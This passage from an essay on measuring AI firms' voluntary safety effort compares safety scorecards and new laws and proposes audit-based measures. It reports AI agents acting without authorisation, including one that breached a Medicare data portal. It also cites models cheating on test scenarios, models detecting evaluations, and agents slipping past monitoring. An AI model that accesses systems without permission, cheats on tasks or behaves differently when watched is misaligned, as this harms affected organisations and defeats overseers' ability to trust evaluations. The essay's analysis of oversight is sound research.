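which gives 1 − 108 ÷ 504, or 0.79. That is higher than the average correlation of 0.54 between ESG ratings, but with eight firms the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.96. Most of the agreement consists of both scorecards putting the same three firms at the top. Among the other five, the rank correlation is only 0.20.

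The result also depends on which scorecards are compared. Six firms appear in both the Transparency Index and the White House study, and the rank correlation between their scores is −0.26. IBM ranks first of the six on transparency and last on the White House promises, while OpenAI ranks fifth on transparency and first on the promises. Leaving out IBM changes the correlation to 0.31, but neither figure means much with so few firms.

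Even a reliable correlation of 0.79 would not show that the scorecards measure safety, because they draw on many of the same disclosures. For example, a firm can earn credit in the Safety Index, the Transparency Index and the White House study by publishing a single web page with the terms of a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding faults. The two indexes also both give credit for publishing a model's system prompt (its standing instructions), describing how the model should behave, and having a public whistleblowing policy.

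If openness accounted for 79 percent of the variation in each scorecard, unrelated errors for the rest, and safety effort for none, the two scorecards would have a correlation of 0.79 with each other and zero with safety effort. A firm that tested its models thoroughly and published nothing would score badly on both.

The overlap is greater still between the Safety Index and SaferAI's work. For its domain on safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but had its own reviewers do the grading. Among the five firms with frameworks in both scorecards, the rank correlation is 0.90. The rankings differ only because Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, whose framework they found vaguer. This agreement shows that different people read similar evidence in much the same way, which is a sign of reliability, but it doesn't show whether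 the firms follow their frameworks.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

A firm can also hire an auditor to certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI published in December 2023. Like ISO 14001, the standard covers procedures, not results, so a certified firm could still release a dangerous model.

A certificate for a cloud service may not cover the training of new models. The standard is also open to any organisation that develops or uses AI, so a certificate does little to distinguish leading developers from ordinary software companies. Neither the Safety Index nor the Transparency Index has an indicator for this certification.

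### What the scorecards do well

The scorecards' makers are unusually frank about the limits of their work, and most of the faults described here come from their own accounts. Stelling and colleagues give a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of their 780 scores, and Wang and colleagues publish a justification for each of their 480. A reader who thinks a point is undeserved can remove it and recalculate the total, which is rarely possible with an ESG rating.

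Raters also have a good reason to give silent firms a zero. If they assumed that undisclosed practices were adequate, firms would have little reason to disclose anything. Some firms have responded to this pressure. In the 2024 edition of the Transparency Index, firms published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In the 2025 edition, 8 of the 13 firms disclosed how they protect their model weights, partly because the index had asked them to. The index and the White House study covered different firms and asked different questions, but these disclosures suggest that some of the zeros in the White House study reflected silence and not an absence of security.

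Scorecards can also show what is feasible, since a firm can hardly call a practice impossible when a competitor has already committed to it. A framework that combined the best existing answer on each of the 65 criteria would score 51 percent, nearly three times the median. On governance it would score 75 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent.

The Current Harms grades in the Safety Index offer some evidence that more open firms have safer products. Among the eight firms in the table, these grades have a rank correlation of 0.91 with the Transparency Index. They are based partly on outside tests of models and reported incidents, so they depend less on what firms choose to publish. However, each reviewer received the evidence for all six domains, so a good opinion of a firm's openness could have raised its harms grade. A correlation between the Transparency Index and the raw test results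 would be more convincing, because reviewers' opinions could not affect it.

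## Building a valid measure of voluntary safety effort at an AI firm

To improve on the scorecards, a measure of voluntary effort should start from each firm's legal duties and then use evidence that a firm can't supply just by writing about itself.

### Fixing the baseline by firm and date

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can meet these legal duties, so a firm that follows it is mostly complying with the law.

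California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A developer whose largest model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have duties in Europe but none under SB 53. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) applies most of its heavier duties only to developers that pass this threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill doesn't set particular standards for the disclosures, so a firm with a weak framework can comply as fully as one with a strict framework.

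New York's RAISE Act, which also covers safety protocols, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and large developers must register with the state by then (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The final version requires firms to report incidents within 72 hours but omits the outside audits included in earlier drafts (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires large AI companies to have yearly independent audits (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026).

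The White House accord of September 2026 creates no new legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so it is not part of the legal baseline. Under the accord, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the work. They later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

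| Practice | 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Voluntary | Duty for large developers in California |
| Publishing risk summaries with new models | Voluntary | Duty for large developers in California |
| Assessing and reducing severe risks | Voluntary | Duty in the EU for the most powerful models |
| Having a yearly outside audit | Voluntary | Illinois has passed a law; voluntary under the accord |
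| Letting the US government vet a model before release | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The first row shows most clearly how a voluntary practice can become a legal duty. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by an organisation that tests AI models, listed 12 published policies in March 2025 and six companies that had promised one but not yet published it. Publishing a framework was then a modest sign of extra effort. SB 53 states that the major developers were already doing this voluntarily, and requires it. A study that counts a published framework as voluntary effort should therefore give a large developer a point for it in 2024 but not in 2026.

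SB 53 also complicates measurement because it requires each large developer to follow its own framework, so the developer partly sets its own legal baseline. Suppose a firm promises in its framework to test every model for eight dangers, and it tests for ten. It exceeds its legal duty by two tests. If it cuts the promise to five the next year but still tests for ten, it appears to exceed its duty by five, although its conduct hasn't changed. The law allows the cut if the firm publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

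The best baseline for every firm is the least demanding framework that would satisfy the law. Anything stricter that a firm promises and does then counts as voluntary. The firm in the example gets the same score for testing in both years, and the researcher records its weaker promise separately.

### What a firm spends and gives up

Safety effort costs money, so an obvious measure is the share of staff or computing power that a firm devotes to it. But it is hard to decide what counts. Teaching a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, but it also makes the product easier to sell. Firms will prefer broad definitions of safety work.

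A share of computing power also depends on the total it is measured against. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI. If OpenAI's computing power later grew tenfold, that amount would be 2 percent of the new total. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised amount. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team.

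An auditor could apply one definition of safety spending to every firm and check the reported figures against payrolls and records of computing jobs. Even then, a firm that finds a cheaper way to do the same safety work will appear to be making less effort, so spending is useful supporting evidence but a poor basis for ranking firms.

**Tests before release.** A firm can easily inflate the number of tests it runs, and SB 53 already requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Voluntary effort lies mostly in how thorough the tests are and whether they can affect the decision to release. If a firm runs 40 tests but finishes 30 of them after the launch, only ten could have stopped the release. A researcher should ask how long outside testers had, whether they could test the model with its safeguards switched off, and what the firm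 changed in response to their findings.

An executive order of June 2026 lets the federal government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but developers don't have to take part (Newsday, 2026). Taking part would be a good sign of voluntary safety effort if outsiders could see which developers did so and what happened next.

**Delays and lost revenue.** A firm that holds back a finished product gives up revenue. Suppose a model would earn $10 million a day and the firm delays it by 30 days for safety reasons. The delay would affect $300 million in sales, but if 80 percent of those sales happen a month later, the firm loses only about $60 million. A shortage of computing power could have caused the same delay, so the researcher needs an internal document from the time that identifies the safety finding behind the decision. The lack of a delay isn't evidence of neglect,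 because a firm that dealt with the risk early may have had no reason to wait.

### Promises that became costly

A promise is most informative when it becomes hard to keep. Several developers once pledged to pause if their models came close to a stated danger threshold before adequate safeguards were ready. These pledges were easy to keep while models were far from the thresholds.

The reviewers for the 2026 *AI Safety Index* said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had since weakened or dropped these commitments, and called this "moving the goalposts" (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Axios also notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Those views may have influenced the reviewers' interpretation, but anyone can compare dated copies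 of a firm's framework to check whether it removed or softened a clause.

Firms can argue for changing their pledges on the grounds that a developer that pauses alone may only hand the lead to a less careful competitor. OpenAI accordingly says in its 2025 framework that it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This may be sensible policy, but it makes the promise weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do at its own expense.

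Researchers can score promises much as Jiang and colleagues scored climate targets, by recording what happened to each one. Suppose a firm has made ten promises, and six have never come due. Of the four that became burdensome, the firm kept two, broke one, and withdrew one close to the deadline. Counting only the broken promise as a failure gives the firm a success rate of 90 percent, even though it kept only half of the promises that became burdensome.

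Counting weakened pledges has the opposite fault, because a firm that never promised to pause has no pledge to weaken and would rank above all four firms the reviewers criticised. It is better to score each firm's current commitments and report the changes alongside that score. SB 53's 30-day rule now requires large developers to leave a public record of material changes.

### Why incident counts punish openness

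By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had also disclosed a testing incident, as Mascellino notes. It would be a mistake to conclude that OpenAI was almost five times as careless as Anthropic. The number that outsiders see is

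published incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share published

| | Actual incidents | Share detected | Share published | Published incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, open developer | 20 | 90% | 100% | 18 |
| Careless, secretive developer | 60 | 20% | 25% | 3 |

The careless developer has three times as many incidents as the other developer but publishes a sixth as many. These totals also aren't adjusted for how much each firm uses its models. A firm that runs a million agents will see more misbehaviour than one that runs a thousand, even if they are equally careful.

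Legally required reports won't give a complete count of incidents either. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is hurt. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test and in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into a website and harmed nobody would usually fall outside the definition. Publishing such a case therefore goes beyond what California requires, and a measure that deducts points for published incidents penalises voluntary disclosure.

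A firm that publishes many cases may still disclose some of them late. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). METR's October 2026 review found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, so even an honest firm may not know how many cases it has had.

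An auditor can estimate how many incidents a firm has missed. Suppose the firm's own monitoring finds 30 in a sample of its records, an auditor who searches the same records separately finds 20, and ten appear on both lists. The firm found half of the auditor's 20, so it probably found about half of all the incidents:

estimated total = 30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60

Ecologists use this method to count fish. It assumes the two searches are independent, so if both tend to miss the same well-hidden incidents, the true total is higher than 60.

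With an estimate like this, the researcher can score a firm on the share of incidents it detected, how quickly it told the people affected, and whether the same fault came back. A firm can then raise its score by looking harder for problems.

### Testing the models directly

Outsiders can also test the models themselves, which doesn't depend on what firms disclose. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios:

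| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These differences are large, and a customer choosing a model should probably care about them. They are harder to interpret as a measure of a firm's effort. Google has one model near the top and another at the bottom, so its rank depends on which model represents the company. A fair comparison would weight each model by how much people use it, or compare only the newest models.

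A good result can also come from general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined models' results on standard tests of ability into one capability score, then checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated closely. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8. A firm could therefore raise its safety score on such a benchmark just by training a bigger model.

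One remedy is to compare each model with others of similar capability. Suppose that, across many models,

expected safety score = 10 + 0.8 × capability

| | Capability | Expected safety score | Actual safety score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 90 | 82 | 80 | −2 |
| Smaller model | 50 | 50 | 60 | +10 |

The larger model is 20 points safer, but the smaller one is safer relative to its capability. Adjusting for capability, like adjusting ESG ratings for company size, removes some real effort from the score if the firms with the most capable models also work hardest on safety. The unadjusted score is the right one for someone who only wants to know which model is safer to use.

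A more capable model may also score better because it can recognise a test and behave better during it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use, though not yet as well as people could. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports more signs that the model recognised it was being evaluated. The model also cheated least in Gray Swan's scenarios. Its low rate may well be genuine, but checking would require comparing it with records of the model's ordinary use, which only OpenAI and its customers have.

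### Small accidents and rare disasters

Incident counts and cheating rates mostly measure frequent events. The disasters that worry people most, such as a model helping to build a biological weapon, may never have happened. A well-documented case at an oil refinery shows the danger of using the rate of frequent events to judge the risk of disasters.

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting it. Flammable liquid escaped and ignited, causing an explosion that killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP set up an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. In January 2007, the panel published its report on BP's five American refineries.

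The Baker Panel found that BP had mainly used injury rates to judge its process safety, meaning its control of fires, explosions and toxic leaks. BP wrongly took improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. Most workplace injuries are things like falls and strained backs. Handrails and better boots prevent many of these injuries but don't stop a tower from overflowing. The American Chemistry Council also bases its safety claims on injury rates.

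Counting disasters doesn't help much because they are so rare. Suppose one firm has a 1 percent chance of a disaster each year and another has a 0.1 percent chance. The first has a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without one, and the second has a 99 percent chance, so ten years without a disaster barely help a researcher tell them apart. To be 95 percent confident that a firm's yearly risk is below 0.1 percent, a researcher would need about 3,000 years of operation without a disaster.

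The panel recommended that BP also track indicators that can warn of an accident before it happens. It had found that BP sometimes failed to promptly fix hazards that its own reviews had identified. An equivalent for an AI firm would be the share of serious security findings it fixes on time, or how often its monitoring catches misbehaviour that a tester has planted.

Some small incidents are evidence about the risk of large ones. If an agent gets past the monitoring that is supposed to stop a dangerous model, the incident matters even if the agent did so only in the course of a coding task. By contrast, an invented reference in an agent's report doesn't show whether the firm could contain the agent. Researchers should therefore sort incidents by which safeguard failed as well as by how much harm they did.

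### Giving auditors access and choosing who pays them

Most of the better measures need someone inside the firm to read incident logs and release decisions, interview staff in confidence, test models before release and plant misbehaviour without warning the monitoring team. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't specify who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would probably benefit from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these questions open.

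Desai gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report. Customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system even if the main risks fall outside that scope. The Baker Panel made a related criticism of BP's internal audits, which concentrated on whether the required management systems existed. BP didn't use the audits to make sure that the systems worked.

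The changes that made auditors in Gujarat more honest could work for AI firms too. A public body would license the auditors, assign them to firms at random, rotate them and have others re-check some of their work. A levy on developers would cover the full cost of a proper audit. New York plans to charge large developers for the cost of oversight under the RAISE Act, according to MultiState. A proposed second version of the act would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors (StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026)). Licensing would help keep out incompetent auditors, but a developer that can choose among licensed auditors may still pick the most lenient.

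An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still depend on it for early access to models, and may avoid harsh findings to keep that access. A legal right of access would address this better than a rule about fees. Random assignment also requires a large enough pool of auditors, and few people can both test an advanced model and examine a company's internal controls. Until there are more of them, mixed teams of technical evaluators and professional auditors are probably the best option.

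### Two firms under two measures

Firm L and Firm M are two invented developers, both large enough to have the full duties under SB 53. The first measure awards 20 points for each piece of public evidence:

| Public evidence | Firm L | Firm M |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | 20 | 20 |
| Published risk summaries with its models | 20 | 20 |
| Signed the White House accord | 20 | 0 |
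| Answered a survey about its safety work | 20 | 0 |
| Has a public page about incidents | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |

The law requires the first two items, so they shouldn't count. Removing them leaves L with 60 points and M with 0, and L still looks much better.

An assigned auditor then spends three months inside each firm and measures four things, none of which the law requires of either firm:

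| Audited conduct | Firm L | Firm M |
|---|---|---|
| Planted misbehaviour that monitoring caught | 15 of 50 (30%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Releases that waited for outside testers to finish | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Serious findings fixed before release | 4 of 10 (40%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Costly promises kept | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Average | 30% | 80% |

The order reverses, with M now ahead of L, because M does more but rarely talks about it, while L does less but publicizes it well. M does better on all four items, so it stays ahead however they are weighted. Real firms will usually have mixed results, so researchers should publish the separate items as well as the average.

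With 50 planted cases at each firm, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap in monitoring. The result for releases is much less firm because each firm had only four. If four of the eight releases waited for the testers and chance alone decided which, at least three of those four would be M's about one time in four.

Disclosure still has value alongside the audited measure. M's secrecy may keep other developers from learning from its methods, and a regulator might reasonably want M to publish more. Openness belongs in a separate score, so that it can't make up for missing safeguards.

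### Tests the measure must pass

An audited measure can also be wrong, so researchers should decide in advance which results would count against it:

| Check | Result that would count against the measure |
|---|---|
| A second team scores the same firm without seeing the first team's marks | The two teams often disagree |
| A firm publishes a document about something it already does | Its score rises |
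| A firm quietly ends a safety practice | Its score stays the same |
| A new law requires a practice | Firms still get credit for it |
| Compare the score with revenue and model capability | The score adds almost nothing to them |
| Compare the score with a confidential survey of the firm's engineers | The engineers describe a very different firm |
| Compare the score with next year's planted tests | High scorers do no better than low scorers |

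The second and third checks are the most useful for telling effort from publicity, and researchers can run them whenever a firm changes its practices or its website. The last check needs new scenarios from a different team. If the same team repeats the same tests, a firm's results may agree from year to year only because the tests miss the same problems each time.

Every item also has to make sense for every firm. Mistral told Axios that the *AI Safety Index* penalises developers whose models anyone can download, because their customers can add their own safety controls. The objection is fair for some items, such as monitoring customers' use, which a developer can't do when its model runs on someone else's computers. Scoring that item would measure the developer's business model rather than its safety effort. But the developer can still test the model for dangerous abilities before release,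 and such tests arguably matter more for a downloadable model, because the developer can't take it back.

### Gaming, secrecy and too few firms

Developers will learn what earns points. They can train their models on published test scenarios, or make only promises they expect to be easy to keep. Auditors can limit this by changing the scenarios and choosing at random what to inspect. If an auditor inspects ten of a firm's 50 safety controls at random, a firm that has prepared only its ten best can expect two of them to be inspected. But outsiders can't judge a test they haven't seen, so auditors should publish scenarios once they stop using them.

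Some secrecy is justified, particularly about how firms protect their model weights. SB 53 lets developers remove such details from published documents if they describe and justify the removal as far as they safely can, and requires them to keep the originals for five years. It also exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. The federal review of new models is even more secretive. In a September 2026 letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked President Trump to release the review's framework.

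Confidential reports could still help regulators. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Independent researchers still wouldn't see them. A workable compromise would be for auditors to publish their scores, methods, scope and a list of what they left out, and for a second team with the same access to repeat part of the work.

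The small number of firms is the hardest problem to solve. A correlation across the nine firms in the *AI Safety Index* has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and one across the six that signed the accord has to reach about 0.81. There are also too few firms to control for size, capability and country at the same time. Testing each firm on hundreds of scenarios makes its score more precise but doesn't increase the number of firms being compared.

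Researchers can learn more by following each firm over time, for example before and after it changes its framework or a new law takes effect. The Illinois audits could provide some of the data if the auditors use the same methods every year. With so few firms, a detailed account of how each one made a difficult release decision may also be more useful than a ranking.
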